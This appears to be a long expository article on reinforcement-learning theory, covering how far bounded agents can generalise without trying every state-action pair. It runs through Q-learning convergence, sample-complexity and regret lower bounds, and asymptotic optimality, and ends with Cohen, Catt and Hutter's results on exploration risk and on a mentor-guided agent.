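# Lossy general intelligence: can a bounded agent generalise without visiting every state-action pair?

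## The question and the concepts it needs

Lossy general intelligence is the idea that an agent with limited memory, computation and experience can act well across a wide range of situations, including new ones, if it discards detail and tolerates some errors. It relies on the claim that situations resemble one another, so an agent with suitable assumptions can infer the results of actions it has never tried, though it will sometimes be wrong. The idea is a reply to the argument that an agent can learn what an action does in a situation only by trying it there. If so, an agent must try every action in every situation to do well everywhere, and no finite agent has time for that.

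Research on the question comes mainly from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Learning theory adds results on how much data a learner needs, and universal artificial intelligence adds a theory of ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety, study mathematical models of agents, including agents much smaller than the world they act in. These fields sometimes use the same word in different senses, and "general", for example, has at least three meanings.

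### Agents and environments

An *agent* interacts with an *environment* in steps. At each step it observes something, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, and a *state-action pair* is a state and one action available in it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for each situation.

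The agent's goal is reward over time, so an action that earns no reward now may still be the right one. Theorists usually multiply each future reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, then add up the results. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach counts as 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps counts as 0.84 (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The *value* of a state under a policy is the total the agent can expect from that state onward. An optimal policy has the highest value.

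The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The agent sees the state, and what happens next depends only on that state, the chosen action and possibly chance. If there are finitely many states and actions, a *tabular learner* can keep a lookup table with one entry for each state-action pair. It fills in each entry separately, sharing nothing between them.

In many environments, an agent cannot observe the state directly. A robot that sees a door in a maze may be in any of several places, and the right move may differ between them. The most general treatment therefore replaces states with the *history*, the full sequence of actions and observations so far. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a history-based environment as a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. A policy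 then maps histories to action probabilities, which is also the definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). This framework covers nearly all environments, but a history grows with every step, so an agent never meets the same one twice.

### Thirty switches

A small example helps distinguish the terms. An agent faces a panel of 30 switches, each on or off, and has 4 actions. In each round it sees the whole panel, picks an action and immediately earns a reward. The reward depends on the switches' setting and the action. The action does not affect which setting comes next.

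Problems of this form are called *contextual bandits*. Murphy's example is an advertising system, where the web page is the context, the choice of advertisement is the action and a click is the reward. The agent's actions don't affect later rounds, so it has to learn but doesn't need to plan, and the value of an action is its expected immediate reward.

The panel has 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 settings. With 4 actions in each, that makes 4,294,967,296 state-action pairs. An agent that tried a new pair every second would need about 136 years to try them all. Storing the complete table is much easier. At four bytes an entry, it takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. But if the agent treats the whole history as its situation, the table becomes too large to store. After ten rounds there are 2^320 possible sequences of actions and settings, a number with 97 digits.

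For the arithmetic that follows, suppose that in every setting exactly one action pays 1 and the other three pay nothing.

### Regret and sample complexity

*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment, chosen with full knowledge of that environment. An agent that keeps choosing at random picks the rewarded action a quarter of the time, so it loses 0.75 a round on average and has a regret of about 750 after a thousand rounds. For an agent that learns, the loss per round shrinks, and total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Since nobody knows the environment beforehand, theorists either bound the regret in the worst environment of some class or average it over the class.

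*Sample complexity* is the amount of experience an agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. The usual guarantee is that an algorithm is "probably approximately correct". *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines this as producing, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of optimal after a specified number of episodes. An episode is one complete run of the task, which for the switches is a single round. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable shortfall from the optimal value, and δ is the largest acceptable risk of exceeding that shortfall.

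*Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) follows Kakade's 2003 definition of sample complexity, which is stricter than Steier's. It counts every time step at which the agent's current policy falls short of optimal by more than ε, including steps taken while the agent is still gathering data. Steier's definition allows any number of mistakes during that period, as long as the policy the learner then returns is good.

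An agent can do badly on regret and well on sample complexity. Suppose that in every setting it picks the rewarded action with probability 0.95 and never improves. Its regret grows by 50 every thousand rounds, but if ε is 0.05, it is good enough by the sample-complexity standard from the first round. Which measure matters more depends on whether a small permanent error is acceptable, which depends partly on the application. Steier bases the case for fixed guarantees on examples such as clinical trials, where an algorithm cannot go on assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while its average improves.

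*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out a standard way to convert a bound on regret into the number of episodes needed to reach a given expected shortfall. Suppose regret after K episodes is at most f × K^(1−α), where f depends on the size of the problem and α lies between 0 and 1. A policy picked at random from the K the agent used then has an expected shortfall equal to the total regret divided by K, which is at most f × K^(−α). Bringing that below ε takes about (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes. When regret grows with the square root of K, as is common, halving the tolerated shortfall takes four times as many episodes.

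### What a learner brings to the data

A *hypothesis class* is the set of environments, reward rules or policies that a learner treats as possible. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true one is in the set. A *prior* gives each possible environment a probability before the learner has any experience.

*Inductive bias* is the broader term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Suppose the agent has tried action 2 in 300 settings that had switch 7 on, and it earned a reward every time. Perhaps action 2 earns a reward whenever switch 7 is on, or perhaps it does so in those 300 settings and no others. Both hypotheses fit the data but give different predictions for a new setting with switch 7 on, so the learner cannot choose between them from the data alone. A prior can settle the choice, but so can the features a programmer picks or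 the form of the function the learner fits.

In the forum discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, one participant granted that an algorithm with something like a uniform prior over how states lead to one another can't learn about a state without visiting it, but added that more sophisticated priors allow much faster learning if the environment really does come from the prior. Much of the disagreement about whether an agent can generalise to states it hasn't visited depends on whether that condition holds.

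Simplicity is the best-known candidate for a bias that might work everywhere. Its formal measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object and halts. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) suggests picturing the shortest such program in a language like Python. A billion zeros have low complexity, while a list of a billion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every object. Because of the halting problem, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but a search through programs can find better and better upper bounds.

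The *universal prior*, due to Ray Solomonoff, turns this into probabilities. Each program gets the weight 2^(−length of program), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The probability of a string x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* equivalently describes it as the chance that a universal computer, fed coin flips as its program, produces output that starts with x. Programs that simulate environments can be weighted the same way, and the idealised agent AIXI plans with such a prior. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior is uncomputable, though *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate it increasingly well.

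In the switch example, listing which action is rewarded in each setting takes two bits per setting, or about 268 megabytes for the whole panel. The rule "Action 2 if switch 7 is on, otherwise action 1" takes one line of code. Rules that short are extremely rare. Counting the available programs shows that fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description even eleven bits shorter than the full list. The universal prior still gives any single short rule far more weight than any single patternless one.

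A *bounded agent* has finite memory, finite computation and finite experience. Abel and colleagues formalise the limit on memory by giving the agent a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy that reads only the current state. Everything the agent carries, such as its network weights and stored memories, counts as part of that state. The definition is broad enough to include a table with a finite-precision entry for each of the 4,294,967,296 pairs, even though no agent could fill the table in a human lifetime. For the switches, the limit on experience is the one that constrains the agent.

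### Meanings of "general" and "lossy"

The most demanding sense of "general" is *optimal in every environment*. It is the strictest version of an idea from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who, according to *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), reduced some 70 definitions of intelligence to an ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), describe that range as all computable environments, and use Legg and Hutter's term "universal intelligence" for the ability to act intelligently across them.

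Another sense is *able to learn any computable task, given unlimited resources*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, relied on in a public dispute over the word. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses a similar working definition, the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. That definition does not specify how much is enough, so an agent could qualify and still know next to nothing about the switches after a thousand rounds.

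Most people who build or test AI systems mean something more modest: *competent across a wide range of tasks that occur*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two such scales. Morris and colleagues set a minimum standard of performance across tasks, and define "competent" as at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels based on how many different tasks an agent has mastered, and the highest level covers the whole range of human cognitive work.

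*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines generality in this modest sense as an agent's expected score on tasks drawn from a given probability distribution, within a given resource budget. A companion measure is the highest score the agent reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks. An agent that scores 1 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.9. Its score on the companion measure is 1 if δ is 0.1, but 0 if δ is 0.05. Calling an agent general is not a definite claim unless the distribution, budget and tolerance for failure (δ) are stated.

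"Lossy" is ambiguous too. It can describe a *compressed representation*, which discards information the agent cannot recover. Every bounded agent with a long enough life has one, because it must represent a growing history with a fixed number of internal states. Once two histories lead to the same state, the agent can no longer tell them apart. "Lossy" can also describe a *tolerated shortfall in reward*, the ε in a sample complexity guarantee.

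Losing information does not imply losing reward, or the reverse. If only switch 7 affects the reward, an agent can ignore the other 29 switches and lose no reward. An agent that records every round in full may still choose badly in a setting it has not seen. Lossy general intelligence involves both kinds of loss. The agent permanently discards information, and the reward it loses stays within a stated limit.

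## Why a learner that treats each state separately must visit them all

The argument that a learner needs exhaustive experience is most rigorous for tabular learners. The standard example is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. A Q-learning agent learns which actions are good from the rewards it receives, without building a model of its environment. In *Q-Learning* (1992), Watkins and Dayan proved that the agent eventually finds the best actions, provided that it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

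### Q-learning and its convergence theorem

The table holds one number, Q(s, a), for each state-action pair. It is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The initial numbers are arbitrary. At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then changes a single entry:

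new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b]

Here γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the entry moves. The part in square brackets is a fresh estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that currently looks best in the next state. Suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The fresh estimate is then 5.5, so the update raises the entry to 2.35 and leaves every other entry unchanged.

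Watkins and Dayan showed that in any finite MDP with bounded rewards, the whole table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. For each state-action pair, the rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Since every rate is below 1, the rates for a pair can sum to infinity only if the agent tries that pair infinitely often.

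Watkins and Dayan's proof treats the agent's experience as a card game. Each card records one step (state, action, reward, next state), and the cards are stacked in order. To value an action in a state, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. At each match, the player tosses a biased coin to decide whether to replay the card or keep searching. The bottom card holds the Q-table's initial values. Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries of the Q-table are exactly the optimal values in this game. If the agent has never tried a state-action pair, no card matches, so the pair's entry is still its initial value.

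Infinitely many tries are necessary because outcomes can depend on chance. An action that succeeds once in a thousand tries will probably fail in all of the first hundred. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that this condition is strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

An agent that will settle for less than the optimum has much less need to meet this condition. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015) studies an agent that only has to reach a reward reliably. The agent keeps one action per state and picks a new one at random when it detects that it has gone in a circle. The paper proves that the agent's policy stops changing in every task where some policy guarantees progress towards a reward, and the final policy may use only some of the states.

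### Independent beliefs

A Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior and updates it on the data, must also visit every state-action pair if its prior treats the pairs as independent, so the requirement is not specific to Q-learning.

Number the pairs from 1 to N, and let θ_z stand for the unknown facts about pair z, namely its average reward and the probability of each next state. Independence means that the prior is a product, P(θ_1) × … × P(θ_N). When the agent tries pair z, the probability of what it then observes depends only on θ_z. The probability of the whole record is therefore also a product, with one factor L_z(θ_z) for the results of trying each pair. (The agent's own choices depend on what it has seen, so they add only a constant, which cancels.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these factors:

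P(θ_1, …, θ_N | data) ∝ [P(θ_1) × L_1(θ_1)] × … × [P(θ_N) × L_N(θ_N)]

If the agent has never tried pair z, L_z is 1 and its beliefs about θ_z have not changed, however many observations it has made of other pairs. The agent may still revise the value it assigns to an untried action, because it may learn more about the states that action could lead to. But it learns nothing about which of those states will follow, or about the immediate reward.

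In the 30-switch example the pairs are not fully independent. Exactly one action is rewarded in each setting, so an agent that finds it knows the other three are not. But if the settings are independent of one another and each action is equally likely to be the rewarded one, the agent has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly in a new setting, however long it has been playing. If settings come up uniformly at random, only about 466 of the first million rounds repeat an earlier setting. The agent's expected regret over the million rounds is about 749,900, against 750,000 for guessing. At one round a second, it would take about 730 years on average to see every setting at least once.

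Tolerating errors doesn't help such an agent much. To bring its average loss down to 0.05 a round while guessing in unfamiliar settings, it must know the rewarded action in 14 of every 15 settings, which is still about a billion.

### How much experience the worst environments require

For MDPs in general, theorists prove lower bounds, which hold for every possible algorithm. The simplest kind gives the learner a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any pair the learner asks about. The learner doesn't have to travel anywhere, so the bound measures only how much data it needs. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, put the number of samples needed to estimate the optimal values at the order of

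SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

multiplied by a logarithm of SA/δ. S is the number of states and A the number of actions in each, so SA is the number of pairs. As before, ε is the tolerance, here for errors in the estimated values, and δ is the risk of exceeding it. Halving ε quadruples the data. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to care about. It is 100 when γ is 0.99, and its cube is a million.

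The cube of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the environments that Azar and colleagues built for the proof. Each state-action pair leads to its own state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. At each step the agent stays there with a probability p close to 1, and otherwise moves permanently to a state with no reward. Changing p by an amount of order (1 − γ)²ε changes the pair's value by ε. Detecting a change of size x in a coin's bias takes around p(1 − p)/x² tosses, and here p(1 − p) is of order 1 − γ. Substituting (1 − γ)²ε for x gives about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for one pair. Azar and colleagues then multiplied by the number of pairs, on the grounds that samples from one pair carry no information about another.

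That step has a gap, which Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, point out. In the environments as Azar and colleagues define them, the pairs share the same p, so samples from one pair *do* carry information about the rest. It is a telling slip, because the multiplication by SA depends entirely on the pairs having nothing in common. Zurek and Chen give a new proof with a different family of environments, in which one slightly better action sits at an unknown pair. They show that a learner which fixes its sample sizes in advance needs at least

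(SA/96) × 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) × log(SA/(8δ))

samples to find a policy within ε/27 of optimal. They also prove that a very plain method, which samples every pair equally often and plans with the estimated model, needs only a constant multiple of this. For learners that choose each sample in the light of earlier ones, they cite a 2020 bound by Feng and colleagues with the same main term and a smaller logarithm. The order of the original result therefore stands.

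For an environment with as many states and actions as the switch panel, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerated shortfall of 0.05 and a 5% risk of failure, Zurek and Chen's formula gives about 567 billion samples, or 132 for each state-action pair. Collecting them at one a second would take 18,000 years. The panel is far easier to learn, because its rewards involve no chance and its actions have no later effects. A tabular learner that could set the switches as it liked would need 2.25 tries per setting on average, which would take about 77 years at the same rate.

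An agent without a simulator also loses reward while it learns. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP with S states and A actions in which its expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). D is the *diameter*, the average number of steps the best policy takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter affects regret because one bad action can land the agent somewhere that takes D steps to leave. The theorem assumes at least ten states and ten actions, a diameter of at least 20 × log_A(S), and at least DSA steps.

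The construction again hides one better action among many otherwise identical ones. Jaksch and colleagues join about S/2 small machines, each with one state that gives no reward and one that gives a reward of 1 per step. Every action that can move the agent from the unrewarded state to the rewarded one does so with probability 4/D, except for one action in one machine, which is slightly more likely to succeed. They make its advantage so small that T steps are barely enough to find it. The algorithm in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is close to the best possible.

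The switch panel has only four actions, and its settings change whatever the agent does, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. If the rewards are noisy, we can still make a rougher calculation by treating each setting as a separate problem with A actions. Jaksch and colleagues cite a worst-case regret of order √(An) for n rounds of such a problem. With T/S rounds in each of S settings, the total regret is of order √(SAT), and the average loss per round is of order √(SA/T). Ignoring constants, that loss takes 1.7 trillion rounds, or about 54,000 years, to fall to 0.05.

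### The combination lock

Learning can also take exponentially long when the table is tiny. The classic example is the *combination lock*, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents as an MDP with H + 2 states, two actions and episodes of H steps. At each step, one action moves the agent forward and the other rules out the reward for that episode, so the agent must choose correctly all H times. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 1/2^H. With 30 steps there are 64 state-action pairs, yet the random agent needs about a billion episodes on average to see its first reward.

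Q-learning agents usually explore in nearly this way. Under the common *ε-greedy* rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε (unrelated to the tolerance ε above) and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the table starts at zero, the regret of this method can be of order A^(H/2) or T, whichever is smaller.

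They also show that a learner can explore efficiently while still using a table. Their version of Q-learning starts every entry at H, the highest total reward possible in an episode, and adds to each update a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that state-action pair more often. Untried actions keep high estimated values, so the agent seeks them out. Its regret is at most of order √(H³SAT), up to logarithms and terms that matter less as T grows. In a lock without randomness, an agent that explores like this and recognises the dead end rules out one wrong action with every failure, so it opens the 30-step lock within 31 episodes.

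Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this *deep exploration* in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, meaning that the agent accepts losses for several steps to reach a place where it can learn something. Locks are still a standard test of it. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a version with two locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1, so an agent may settle for the smaller reward before it has opened the lock with the larger one.

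The figure of 31 episodes assumes that the agent can see where it went wrong. If it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, it can do no better than try sequences one by one, which takes about 537 million attempts on average. Trying one sequence then teaches it almost nothing about the others, so the number of attempts again depends on the size of the table.

### What the bounds establish

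An agent that shares nothing between state-action pairs has to visit them all, whatever its environment is like. It would have to do so even if the rewarded action on the panel depended on switch 7 alone, a rule that an agent with shared parameters could learn quickly. A separate claim, easily confused with this one, is about the set of possible environments. If the environment may be *any* MDP with S states and A actions, then every learner, including a neural network, needs experience of order SA in the worst case. Neither claim covers an agent that shares information between pairs in an environment where the pairs are related.

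Worst cases can also be unrepresentative. Osband and colleagues note that the bound of Jaksch and colleagues is for the hardest MDP of a given size and may not hold on average under a prior. They add that algorithms built for the worst case tend to be too cautious in typical environments. Jaksch and colleagues prove that when the best policy beats the second best by a clear margin, their algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with T, but this bound still increases with S and A.

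Taking an average instead of the worst case doesn't remove the need for visits. The switch calculation with independent settings already averaged over all possible reward rules, as the no free lunch theorems do, and the agent still learned nothing about new settings. The need comes from the assumption that the pairs are unrelated. Zurek and Chen's proof builds in this assumption by placing the better action where no other pair gives a clue to it. We can prove mathematically that such environments exist, but how often an agent will meet one is an empirical question that none of these theorems answers.

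## What success in every computable environment demands

A learner that shares information between related situations can escape the lower bounds for tables. A stronger argument for exhaustive experience doesn't assume a table, a finite set of states or unrelated situations. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible in any environment that a computer program could simulate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one further assumption, an agent that meets this requirement will keep trying everything it can, including things that may destroy it.

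### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of the demand. They rescaled values to lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do, so a value of 1 means the highest possible reward at every step from then on. An agent's shortfall after a given history is the value of the best policy from that point minus the value of its own policy. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the shortfall shrinks to zero over time in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average shortfall over all steps so far shrinks to zero in every such environment. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

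Suppose that the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. An agent chooses "down" at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and "up" at all others. It chooses "down" only 20 times in its first million steps, so its average shortfall tends to zero and it meets the weak standard here. But with a discount factor of 0.99, its value drops 0.005 below the optimum each time it chooses "down", however late that is, so it fails the strong standard.

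Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy *from where the agent now is*, whereas regret compares it with the best policy from the start. The difference matters if the environment contains a *trap*, a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Once the agent is inside, even the best policy cannot get it out. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent therefore counts as optimal after it walks into an inescapable "hell". Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, so it is more surprising that meeting it is dangerous.

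### Agents that meet the standard

Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic, computable agent can be even weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Given such an agent's program, we can write an environment that runs the program to find the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent never receives any reward, though another policy would receive 1 at every step. This environment is about as complex as the agent, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial in this way.

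If agents need not be computable, whether a weakly optimal one exists depends on how it discounts the future. With a constant discount factor, one does exist. It acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its experience so far, but sometimes switches to a burst of random actions. A burst starts at step t with probability 1/t and lasts about log t steps, so the bursts get longer but take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that becomes more far-sighted with age, giving half its weight at step t to rewards after step 2t. It would need bursts as long as its whole life so far, which would lose too much reward, so no such agent can be even weakly optimal.

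No deterministic agent with a computable discount function can be strongly optimal. In an environment where up pays 1/2 and down pays nothing, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing down many times in a row. A deterministic agent produces one fixed sequence of actions here, so with a discount factor of 0.99 there is a step T after which it never plays down 29 times in a row. A second environment can be identical until step T but then pay 1 for down from the 29th consecutive play onwards. Pursuing that reward is worth about 0.75, but the agent never discovers it, so its value stays at 1/2 or below.

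*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids this result with Inq, an agent that acts partly at random. An agent that takes the action "down" with probability 1/t at step t will take it infinitely often, yet its expected loss at step t shrinks to zero as t grows. Inq extends this to whole sequences of actions, so there is no fixed step T after which it is certain to stop exploring.

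Inq starts with a prior similar to the universal prior, which covers all computable environments, including random ones. Most of the time it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. Otherwise it follows an "expedition", a plan that it expects to change its beliefs as much as possible. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore. It decides again at every step whether to continue the expedition, because if it committed to long ones, its value would drop sharply each time it began one.

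Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Its probability of exploring therefore falls to zero, and its predictions about every course of action become accurate. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly optimal with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. But Inq isn't computable, and they note that a small change to Lattimore and Hutter's argument also rules out computable agents that act at random.

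### Why the agent must try everything

The 2020 theorem depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the *No Heaven* assumption, that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't receive nearly the maximum at almost every step forever.

The panel of 30 switches can illustrate the theorem after two changes. First, the rewarded action gives 0.8 instead of 1, because the original panel's best policy earns 1 in every round, which would violate the assumption. Second, the panel has a fifth action, a red button that gives no reward and has a 1% chance of cutting the power permanently. Once the power is off, every action gives 0.

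Suppose the agent has pressed the button 100 times, to no effect, and never presses it again. Its experience also fits a different computable environment, in which the 101st press and every later round earn 1. There the agent would forever earn at least 0.2 a round less than it could, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. To succeed in both environments it must press the button again, and if nothing happens, the same argument applies to the 102nd press. The chance that the power is still on is 37% after 100 presses and 0.7% after 500, and it tends to zero as the presses continue. Once the power goes off, the agent can earn only 0, so it still counts as asymptotically optimal.

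The general result replaces the button with any computable plan of m steps. It also replaces "at the panel" with any *context*, a type of history that a program can recognise. If the context recurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent will carry out the whole plan from that context infinitely often, with probability 1. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the context keeps recurring, but the agent completes the plan from it only n times.
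2. Define a rival environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan has been completed n + 1 times, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program can simulate it, because programs can simulate the true environment, follow the plan and recognise the context.
3. The agent never completes the plan again, so its experience is the same in both environments.
4. If the plan has one step, then each time the context recurs, the agent could reach a value of 1 in the rival environment by taking that step. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The shortfall never shrinks to zero, so the agent isn't optimal in the rival environment, which contradicts the starting assumption.
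5. For longer plans, add one step at a time. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the maximum reward, and the same argument shows that it must take the last step too.

The main theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recurring opportunity to cause it remains. To see why, suppose some plan, started from a recurring context, has at least a probability ε of causing an event. The agent carries out the plan infinitely often, and the chance that the event hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents if the share of time they spend in the context doesn't vanish.

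One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent "incapacitated", because they reason that an advanced agent with no way left to destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They accept that an event could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity, such as somebody removing the red button.

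Unlike a tabular learner, Inq can learn about all situations at once, because each program in its prior makes predictions for all of them. It still has to keep trying everything, because some of those programs predict that the next try will turn out differently from the earlier ones.

### Who needs this guarantee

An agent has to try everything if it is guaranteed to succeed eventually in every computable environment, but not merely because it considers them all possible. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe their results as applying to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". Their own discussion of AIXI shows this: AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment, yet it may stop exploring, and it isn't asymptotically optimal.

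No computer program can have the guarantee, so the theorem does not apply directly to any bounded agent. Restricting the class of environments may make a computable agent possible, but it may not remove the danger. The proof requires only the true environment and its rivals, the versions that become perfect after one more try, so an agent with a guarantee over any class that includes them faces the same danger as Inq. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent would be destroyed.

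In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the guarantee covers universes in which the laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow. The reader argued that someone who knows they won't change can get optimal results without exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the true environment exists and that a person could follow it, but said that the reader was only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics. Cohen argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us either to forgo knowledge, and perhaps good policies, or to destroy ourselves. Slowing down some areas of science for fear of discovering a technology that civilisation could not survive would be a choice to forgo knowledge.

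The reader is right about the theorem. Nobody needs to press the red button 500 times in case the 501st press leads to paradise. Cohen's reply is instead that some actions are both informative and possibly fatal, so an agent can't safely learn their results by trying them. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that people try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, while being quite confident that the food won't kill them.

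### Settling for less

The simplest alternative is to stop requiring optimality in every environment and instead maximise expected reward under a prior. Such an agent explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either never gives a reward, which has a prior probability of 1/2, or gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards. The prior probability that these rewards begin at the first step is 1/4, and the probability decreases for later starting steps. Trying action 1 once at the start, and sticking with it if it gives a reward, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

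If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will never yield one rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good. If action 1 starts to yield rewards at step 500, the agent will keep getting half the reward it could. An agent that can leave the red button alone has to accept losses like this. A bad prior can also make the agent too timid. If the prior gives enough weight to a world where raising the agent's left arm leads to permanent ruin, the agent will never raise it and never learn that doing so is harmless.

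A prior can also give some environments no probability, such as those in which the 101st press of a button brings paradise. Whether this helps depends on which environments remain. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a pair of environments such that every learner does badly in at least one. In the first, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B leads permanently to a bad one. In the second, the effects are reversed. Exploring doesn't help, because the first action can't be undone. If the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad one gives 0, an agent that picks A with probability p has an expected regret over T steps of (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them.

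Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. The bound of Jaksch and colleagues, for example, is informative only if the diameter is finite. Kosoy notes that this assumption is plainly false in the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. Without the assumption, approximating the best policy under a prior is NP-hard even when the prior contains only a few deterministic environments, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

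### Learning from a mentor

An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor who already knows what to avoid. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee. Most of the time it maximises expected reward under its beliefs, as Inq does. When it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy.

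If Mentee's discounting is suitable and it considers the mentor's true policy possible, the probability that it defers to the mentor provably falls to zero, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy and its own, it won't keep following a policy that does worse than the mentor's. It may do better than the mentor because it plans for itself.

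Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, dispensers that give a reward of 1 three times in four, and traps that give −30 forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, the agent Inq, and two weakly optimal agents. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps, while the other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison is uneven because only Mentee had a mentor. Still, it shows that a mentor that doesn't know how to find rewards can be useful just by avoiding traps.

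Mentee's guarantees don't make it safe overall. Cohen and colleagues say it could still generalise badly and enter a trap while acting on its own beliefs.

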